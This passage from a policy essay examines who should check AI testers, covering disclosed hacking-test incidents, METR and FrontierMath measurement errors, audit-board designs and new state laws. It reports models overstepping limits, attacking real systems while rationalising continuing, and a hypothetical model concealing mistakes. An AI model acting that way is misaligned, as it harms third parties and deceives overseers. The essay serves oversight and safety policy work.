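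Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that several incidents with a shared cause are still several incidents. Irregular did not say how many incidents there were or when it would make its planned improvements, so outsiders cannot check whether it has made them. The Record contrasted this with AISI, which had said how many incidents there were, when it detected them and which models were involved. The Record also criticised Irregular for not saying whether affected third parties had been notified, which seems too harsh because Irregular's post says it made sure they were.

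Omer Nevo, Irregular's co-founder, was more direct in Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*. The firm is expanding its manual review of transcripts and creating an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It has also promised a white paper on how to run hacking tests safely. These steps are sensible, but Irregular's own staff would carry out all of them.

#### Anthropic's second diagnosis

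In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and their written reasoning suggested that they believed it. By September, the company instead thought that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to complete the task.

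Anthropic reached this view partly by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have relied only on what Claude had written to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

The difference affects what developers should fix. A reader of the July account alone could have concluded that an isolated test environment would solve the problem, but the September account also gives reasons to worry about the models. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful act about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to about 30% of the time.

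Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. It covered 141,006 runs but missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, including the transcripts of the fourth incident. Staff found the missing set in August while collecting material for an outside review that Anthropic had asked METR to conduct, before the review had produced any findings. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

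### Wrong measurements

A tester can also publish a wrong number. This harms no one directly, but developers and governments may then prepare for the wrong level of danger.

#### METR's time horizons

In March 2026, METR corrected its time-horizon estimates for recent models, lowering them by up to 20%. A 20% cut would reduce a published 50% horizon of ten hours to eight.

A 20% error is small compared with the uncertainty in such estimates, and would be hard to notice inside a range as wide as METR's for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But while random errors tend to cancel out across many models, an error that raises the estimates for all the recent ones makes progress look faster than it is. If horizons double every four months, an estimate that METR later cut by 20% would have put a model between five and six weeks ahead of its true place on the trend.

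For a safety test, this was the less dangerous direction. A government that believed METR's earlier figures would have prepared slightly too soon.

#### Epoch AI's mathematics problems

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems for testing models. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If an official answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. But correcting an unclear question may leave its answer unchanged, so 42% of the marks were not necessarily wrong.

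Errors of this kind do most damage to the scores of the best models. Suppose a test has 50 problems and the official answers to ten of them are wrong, spread evenly across easy and hard problems:

| Model | Problems it really solves | Correct answers marked wrong | True score | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5 | 1 | 10% | 8% |
| Strong | 45 | 9 | 90% | 72% |

The weak model's score is nearly right, so the fault could go unnoticed for years. The strong model looks much less capable than it is, which is dangerous if the test measures a harmful skill. Testers can look for such errors by checking the problems on which several strong models give the same answer but the official answer is different.

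Wrong measurements also have no victim who might complain. An outsider can find the error only by repeating the calculation or checking the answers, which requires access to the data. Keeping the questions private protects the test, but it means fewer people could notice a mistake. A second tester could check the answers under a confidentiality agreement.

### How the failures came to light

"Not confirmed" in this table means that it is uncertain who first found the failure, or whether an outsider reviewed it.

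| Case | Who found it | Who made it public | Outside review | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking test | AISI's security team | AISI | AISI planned one by METR | A pause, then new internet controls, monitoring and test design |
| Irregular's tests of Anthropic's models | Anthropic | Anthropic | An eight-week investigation by METR, which the two can extend | New monitoring, and conditions that outside testers must meet |
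| Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models | Irregular told OpenAI | OpenAI | None announced by 4 August | OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing |
| Irregular's test of Meta's model | Not confirmed | The Information, then Meta | Not confirmed | Meta began an investigation |
| METR's time horizons | Not confirmed | METR | Not confirmed | Lower estimates for recent models |
| Epoch AI's FrontierMath | Not confirmed | Epoch AI | Not confirmed | A corrected set of problems |

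AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all publicly disclosed the attacks within about a week of learning about them, although the news was embarrassing. AISI and Anthropic also described their own mistakes in detail. Self-reporting can therefore work once an organisation knows something has gone wrong.

It worked less well at getting organisations to look for incidents. Hugging Face reported the breach, OpenAI disclosed the attack five days later, and that disclosure led Anthropic to search its old transcripts. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, as two of the organisations in Anthropic's cases did, the attacks in Irregular's tests might still be unknown. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) used the Hugging Face case to argue for stronger information-sharing requirements.

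Meta's case is harder to judge. Ticong (2026), in *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*, reported that the company planned to publish more once it had established the facts. Meta may already have been preparing a disclosure when the news came out, or it might have said nothing if the press hadn't reported the incident.

Outside review was also uneven. Anthropic agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information with it. This should let METR examine Anthropic's side of the misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular did not announce a comparable investigation of its own systems, even though three developers had relied on them. METR is a competent reviewer, but it depends on Anthropic for access to unreleased models.

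One detailed report from AISI and one vague one from Irregular are too few to show that government testers are more candid than private firms. The difference could equally come from Irregular's duties to its clients, its fear of lawsuits or the habits of the people in charge. We also can't calculate from these cases how often tests go wrong, because nobody knows how many failures went undiscovered.

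The number of incidents a tester discloses may even be misleading. Suppose two testers each have ten serious failures in a year. One monitors its tests closely, finds eight and reports them all. The other rarely checks its logs, finds one and reports it. A developer that chose the tester with fewer disclosed incidents would hire the one that rarely checks its logs.

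## Who should be allowed to check the testers?

No single body could check every tester well. For private evaluators, the best candidate is a professional oversight board that can inspect their work and bar them from testing, as long as a second evaluator can repeat the most important tests. Government institutes need other checks, because a private board has no authority over them. California and Illinois passed laws in 2026 that will provide parts of such a system from 2028.

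Checking a tester should continue after it has been approved. Tarn Evaluations, the invented tester of Larkfield's L-5, reported that the model concealed a mistake in 6 of 400 runs. Before the test, a checker would ask whether Tarn's staff could do the work and keep an unreleased model safe. Afterwards, the checker would read some of the 400 transcripts and confirm that the researcher who used to work at Larkfield took no part. If Tarn had made up the figure, someone would need the power to stop Tarn from testing again.

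### Seven candidates

The ratings in this table are judgements, and a well-designed law could improve several of them.

| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Security | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | High | Very low | High | Low |
| A regulator | Depends on whom it can hire | Free of developers' money, but exposed to politicians | High | Mixed |
| An accreditation body | Good on procedures, weaker on results | Moderate, since testers usually pay it | High, since it rarely needs the model | Moderate |
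| A professional oversight board | Potentially high | High, if neither developers nor testers control it | Moderate | High, if the law makes it publish |
| Other evaluators | High | Moderate | Lower, since one more organisation gets the model | High |
| Legislatures and public audit offices | High on money and procedure, low on AI | High for audit offices, mixed for legislatures | Depends on clearances | High |
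| Outside researchers | Varies | Usually high | Low for unreleased models | High |

#### Developers and regulators

Developers are often the first to notice a tester's mistakes. Irregular, for example, learned from Anthropic about the attacks in its own tests. A developer should therefore be able to correct a tester's facts and insist on security rules. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. But if a developer could also judge its tester's competence, it might call a harsh tester incompetent.

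A regulator can have the legal power to demand a tester's records, while a private body usually needs a contract. But a regulator would struggle to find staff, because developers and evaluators recruit from the same small field. It might also have its own reasons to keep quiet, as CAISI's months without publishing suggest.

#### Accreditation bodies

An accreditation body checks whether an organisation meets a published standard, usually before the organisation starts work and then at intervals. Many medical and food laboratories are accredited this way. Their accreditors can require them to analyse samples whose contents the people running the test already know.

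An AI accreditor could do something similar. Suppose it trains a small model to sabotage one in every 50 programming tasks that mention a deadline, and gives ten evaluators a week to find out what is wrong with it. If eight of them find the sabotage and Tarn does not, the accreditor has evidence about Tarn's ability that it could not get from a questionnaire. The model need not be a frontier model, so a leak would do little harm. However, a tester who is good at finding planted faults may still miss an unfamiliar one.

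Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, so a firm could be accredited for biology but not for hacking. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, could provide some of the rules, though evaluators now fill in its checklist themselves.

#### Other evaluators

A second evaluator who repeats a test can find errors that an inspector reading the paperwork would miss, but repeating an investigation can be expensive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article carried by Sen. McNerney's office. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR did its analysis with a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. Anyone repeating the work would need either that much money or more free credits from the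 company under investigation. It would also help to use a different developer's model for the analysis, since models from the same family may miss the same things.

Evaluators also compete for contracts and donations, and many of them know each other. A repeat test is more convincing if the second team did not choose the original methods and has no stake in the first team's reputation.

#### Audit offices and outside researchers

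Legislatures can call witnesses and change the law, but their members may care more about embarrassing an opponent than about the quality of a test. Public audit offices, such as Britain's National Audit Office and the US Government Accountability Office, are less partisan. They know how to audit spending and procedures, and could hire specialists for the technical work. They are better suited to checking government testers than private ones.

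Outside researchers need no permission to criticise published work. Joe Bak-Coleman found gaps in METR's AEF-1 checklists by comparing them with METR's own disclosures. But researchers cannot find mistakes in records they never see, and giving every critic access to unreleased models would be reckless. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", legal protections for researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices. These protections would help a researcher who finds a fault in a public model and fears that the developer will sue.

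### Who can check a government institute?

California's new laws would not provide a way to check AISI or CAISI. SB 813's definition of an AI auditor lists people, partnerships, academic institutions, non-profits and corporations, but not government bodies, and a state agency has no power to suspend a federal institute. A private accreditor could examine an institute that invited it, but could not stop an institute that failed from testing.

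Ministers can stop an institute, but they may want its results to look good. A public audit office is a better choice because it reports to legislators rather than to the department that runs the institute. The National Audit Office can examine DSIT, AISI's parent department. The office is not allowed to question the merits of government policy, so it could ask why nobody had set up monitoring for AISI's July hacking test, but not whether Britain should be testing models.

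AISI has discussed an independent review of that incident with METR, which has the technical knowledge an audit office lacks. But METR cannot compel AISI to show it anything, and both need cooperation from the same developers. A joint review by an audit office and technical specialists would have both legal authority and technical knowledge.

Only people with security clearances can check classified work. Suppose CAISI concludes, after a secret test, that a model cannot break into a certain military system. A cleared inspector could check that the staff ran the test as they described it, that the results support the conclusion, and that no official changed the conclusion. The inspector could then publish one sentence saying that the public conclusion matches the full file. Readers could rely on that statement only if the inspector were equally free to publish that the conclusion does not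 match.

Another country's institute could also repeat some tests. But this summer's dispute over British access to American models showed how quickly that help can become unavailable.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues proposed an oversight board for private auditors in January 2026. It would be a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that inspects the auditors of public companies. The government would give final approval to the board's standards, and the board could hold auditors to account, for example by revoking their accreditation. Keeping the board outside government is meant to let it change its methods as quickly as the industry changes.

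The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, whose work such a board might inspect, so they have an interest in rules that their organisations could meet. But they also put their names to a paper that would let someone else exclude them, though it notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

#### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who has interviewed a company's staff and read its records can say more than one who has only tested its model. The paper proposes AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference visible:

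| Level | Basis for the auditor's conclusion | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on company information and mainly covers particular systems | The best of current practice, recommended as a starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider view of the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
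| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and broader coverage of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An oversight board could use the levels to check whether a tester's evidence supports its claims. If Tarn claimed AAL-2 but had taken Larkfield's word that its monitoring worked, the board could rule that the evidence supported only AAL-1. The paper also proposes that conclusions lapse when their assumptions stop being true, so Tarn's result for the 2 March checkpoint would not automatically apply to the model Larkfield released in April.

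Until AAL-4 audits are feasible, a company determined to deceive its auditor might succeed, and a board that inspects only the auditor's files might not notice.

#### Money and shares

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

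A limit on the share of revenue an audit firm can earn from any one client would be harder to apply in AI than in accounting, because AI has so few clients. Suppose the limit is 15%. A firm that earned all its income in equal parts from the six companies that signed the White House accord would get 16.7% from each and break the rule. To comply, it would need a seventh client, other kinds of work or a grant. The limit could start higher and fall as the market grows, or auditors could be paid from a common fund.

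Limits on equity are easier to meet. An auditor can refuse to hold shares in developers and require its staff to sell theirs, although people who recently left a developer may be unable to sell immediately. Until they sell, they could work on other companies' models, as long as their shares didn't give them a reason to be harsh on a competitor.

#### Does the comparison with accounting hold?

Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the Enron scandal. The law required it to inspect firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and smaller firms at least once every three years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the board, which gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on public companies.

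AI testing and auditing share the same basic problems. In both, a company pays an examiner to check confidential records for outsiders who cannot see them. The examiner wants to be hired again, and the outsiders cannot tell a careful report from a careless one. An inspector who can open the examiner's files, and whose budget the examiner does not control, helps with these problems.

It is weaker in three respects.

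There are only a few dozen independent evaluators, so if a board barred one, developers might have nobody else who could do the same test. The board would therefore hesitate to bar anyone, and the evaluators would know it. The board needs milder penalties, such as suspending an evaluator from one kind of test or requiring another firm to review the evaluator's next three reports.

Unlike most financial auditors, AI auditors have few clients, and one that loses OpenAI or Anthropic may lose much of its work. Inspections therefore cannot remove the pressure to please the client.

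AI evaluators have nothing comparable to the detailed rules accountants have for recording a sale. METR got very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it treated cheating, and an inspector could not have called any of them simply wrong. For now, a board should ask whether an evaluator followed the method it had announced, disclosed reasonable alternatives and kept the evidence. It should be slow to punish an unusual method, because the usual one may turn out to be worse.

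AI also changes faster than corporate accounts, and developers may replace a model within months. An inspector who came every three years would examine tests of models no longer in use. The board could instead inspect a few randomly chosen reports soon after each major release.

### What the laws provide

Five schemes differ widely on who admits testers, removes them, pays them and reads their reports. Three are already law, the EU Code of Practice is voluntary, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

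| Scheme | Who admits testers | Who can remove them | Who pays | Who sees the full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | A state agency | The agency | The assessed company may pay | The law does not require anyone outside the contract to see it |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors register with the same agency | The agency, except that a separate board deals with accountants | The audited company may pay | The audited company |
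| Illinois SB 315 | The developer chooses | The developer, by hiring someone else | The developer may pay | The developer; the state and the public get redacted copies |
| US FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers, but the licensing authority is not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, using the Code's criteria | The developer, by choosing someone else | Not confirmed | The AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows |

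#### California: designation and registration

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations". The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria and write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Those procedures must take account of false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and doubts about an organisation's competence, which is close to what a good oversight board would look at.

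The scheme is much weaker on candour. A designated organisation sends the agency and the legislature an annual report about its methods, governance and funding, but does not have to include its findings. Developers do not have to hire a designated organisation, and the office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary.

Legislators removed a much stronger incentive for developers to take part. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises an earlier version of the bill, under which private bodies approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models. If a certified model then hurt someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Developers would have had good reason to seek the most lenient certifier. The final law treats an audit as relevant but not decisive evidence in such a case,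 which is safer but gives developers less reason to volunteer.

AB 1405 covers audits of whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may do these audits (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A test of whether a model can build a weapon may not count as one, so an evaluator like METR may be able to do much of its current work without registering.

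To register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies information about its services and standards. The agency then issues a number without testing the auditor's competence. The auditor must display this number in its advertising, where customers could mistake it for a mark of quality. The agency can later remove an auditor that breaks the rules, for instance by assigning unqualified staff.

Those rules are stricter than AEF-1 on jobs. An individual may not negotiate for work with a company while auditing it, which would have excluded the METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic if the rule had applied to that assessment. An auditor also may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had a material role in the subject of the audit. An earlier version also banned individuals from joining the company within 12 months after an audit, and without that ban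 they could start negotiating for a job there soon after signing the report.

Licensed accountants can satisfy many of AB 1405's requirements by following their profession's standards. If the agency decides one of them has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The board has experience with conflicts of interest, but would need help to judge whether an accountant had misunderstood an AI system.

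#### Illinois: a compulsory audit without a gatekeeper

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law and its own published safety framework.

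The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets auditors see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer can make them work on its premises or forbid them to copy documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. For example, Anthropic could not hire Goodfire for such an audit if it still owned shares in Goodfire. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the results.

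The audit provisions create no body to approve or remove auditors. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", but the developer is the first to judge that. In its report, the auditor must list its staff, their conflicts of interest and the methods used. The developer then publishes a redacted version within 30 days and sends the same version to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, so the evidence should survive if a dispute reaches a court.

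#### Washington and Brussels

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* describes a system of audits and licensed independent verifiers. The commerce secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

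*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, reports that an earlier draft by the same two sponsors would have had CAISI license the verifiers. CAISI, which tests models and promotes the American industry, would then also have decided who else could examine that industry. A finding that embarrassed a leading company could have put the verifier's licence at risk. Federal legislation was still stalled on 10 September, according to MLex (2026), which expected other states to follow California in 2027.

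The EU Code of Practice lets developers choose their evaluators but sets conditions. Evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience testing models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect confidential business information. The developer has to explain its choice to the AI Office, so a regulator can at least question a poor one. The Code does not create a register of approved evaluators, and a competent newcomer has no official way to prove it qualifies.

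### One disputed finding under two laws

Suppose that in 2029 Larkfield hires Tarn to audit whether it followed its safety framework. Larkfield had promised extra safeguards for any model that solved at least 10 of 20 difficult hacking exercises. Its staff counted nine solutions by its model L-8, so it released L-8 without those safeguards. Tarn counts 11. They disagree about two exercises in which L-8 found the hidden text through a fault in the test environment. Tarn treats these as successes, while Larkfield says they prove nothing about L-8's skill.

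#### In Illinois

Tarn reports that Larkfield materially departed from its framework. Larkfield publishes the report within 30 days but removes the description of the two exercises, citing cybersecurity. State officials get the same redacted copy. Readers can see that Tarn and Larkfield disagree, but they don't have enough information to decide who is right.

The law forbids Larkfield from making materially false statements about complying with its framework, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and Larkfield's view of the two exercises may well be reasonable. Nobody rules on Tarn's competence or on the correct count, and Larkfield hires a different auditor the following year.

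#### In California

The same audit would probably fall under AB 1405, because California law requires Larkfield to comply with its framework. Tarn gives its report to Larkfield, and AB 1405 does not require either to publish it. A Larkfield manager then complains to the state agency that Tarn used unsound methods.

The agency can investigate and obtain the information it needs from Tarn, which has to keep its evidence for at least ten years. Before removing Tarn from the register, the agency has to give it written reasons and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. These rules give California a way to deal with a bad auditor, and Illinois has no equivalent. But the agency would be deciding whether Tarn had broken the rules, not whether L-8 solved enough exercises, and the public might never hear about either question.

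#### What would settle it

A second evaluator could repair the fault and run the two disputed exercises ten times each. Suppose L-8 solves one in seven of ten attempts and never solves the other. If one reliable solution counts as a success, the fair total is ten. Tarn's count would then be one too high, but Tarn would still be right that Larkfield should have added the safeguards. Neither law requires this second test, which might take a few days.

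### Who checks the checker?

If Tarn needs an oversight board, that board seems to need an overseer too, and so on without end. The history of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) shows that this is a practical worry. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges that included using stolen information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of the people involved had worked for the PCAOB.

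One answer is to let a single authority make the final decision, and to make that authority as good as possible. Developers then know whose rules to follow, and an excluded evaluator knows where to appeal. But nobody may notice when the authority is wrong.

The alternative is to let several bodies check each other. Suppose a single authority misses 20% of serious faults, while three weaker checkers each miss 40%. If the three make mistakes independently, all of them will miss the same fault only 6.4% of the time, so together they would do better than the single authority.

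Their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, though. Suppose all three use the same software, which cannot detect one fault in ten, and each misses two in five of the rest. Together they would miss about 16% of faults, not much better than the single authority. Adding a fourth checker with the same software would help less than giving one of the three a different method. The checkers would also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly criticises 5% of sound reports, about 14% of sound reports would be criticised by at least one checker.

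It therefore makes sense to let many people look for faults in testers' work but let only one board exclude a tester. The board should publish its reasons and answer to a court. It could still overlook a bad evaluator, but another evaluator or a researcher could produce evidence that made its failure to act hard to defend, so the system does not depend on a final checker who never makes mistakes.

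However, repeating a test cannot replace inspection. A second evaluator can rerun L-8 to check how many exercises it solved, but only someone with access to Tarn's records could discover that Tarn's director had secretly accepted a job at Larkfield.

Being invited to join a test also doesn't mean an institute can repeat it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined joint tests by the international network of AI institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and Britain, Kenya's institute designed tasks about fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili. There is no record that Kenya ran the models itself, and its contribution doesn't show that it could have repeated the test and challenged the result. For members to check one another, several need their own computing power and access to the models, or the others will be relying on whoever runs them.

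### Objections to an oversight board

#### Developers could capture it

Developers have more money and staff than anyone else in the field, so they could dominate the writing of the standards. SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know what is technically possible. Competitors may expose each other's self-serving proposals, but all developers would benefit from rules that made audits shallow.

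A board could take technical advice from developers without giving them votes. It would also need to make its inspectors wait before joining a developer or an audit firm, since an inspector who hopes for such a job has the same conflict of interest as an evaluator who does. A compulsory levy on developers could fund the board, so that no company could withhold its share after an unwelcome decision.

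#### Politicians could control it

The White House told CAISI to stop publishing, which shows how easily officials can silence a body inside the government. The power to license testers would let them go further. An administration that disliked METR's donors, for example, could withdraw METR's licence without showing that any of its findings were wrong.

Keeping the board outside government reduces this risk but does not end it, because the government would still approve the board's standards under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues. Fixed terms for board members would help, as would AB 1405's rule that an auditor gets written reasons and a chance to respond before removal. These protections would also slow the removal of a dangerous tester, so the board could briefly suspend a tester's access to unreleased models while it heard the case.

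#### It could cost too much

The California agency that would administer AB 1405 estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The final law allows the agency to charge auditors fees up to the reasonable cost of administering it. If the estimate still held and auditors split the whole cost equally, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year if there were 20 of them, or $25,000 to $50,000 if there were 200.

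This cost is small compared with what developers spend on a frontier model, but it could ruin a three-person evaluator, which is another argument for charging developers. Inspections would also take up evaluators' time, which is already short before a release, so the board should do most of its work afterwards.

#### It could exclude small and foreign evaluators

Large firms can afford a compliance department, and rules based on how they work may exclude specialists who find problems that others miss. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations lacking some of the necessary skills could work as subcontractors or in consortia. If each speciality had its own endorsement, Kenya's institute could qualify to test for fraud in Kiswahili without first proving that it could test for biological weapons.

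Money and access are harder to provide than an endorsement. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power. In the 12 African projects it examined, evaluators who designed the work but did not control the computers, models or funding were at most partly independent. An oversight board could pay for computing time from its levy, but it could not overrule an export order like the one in June, which applied to foreign nationals regardless of their qualifications.
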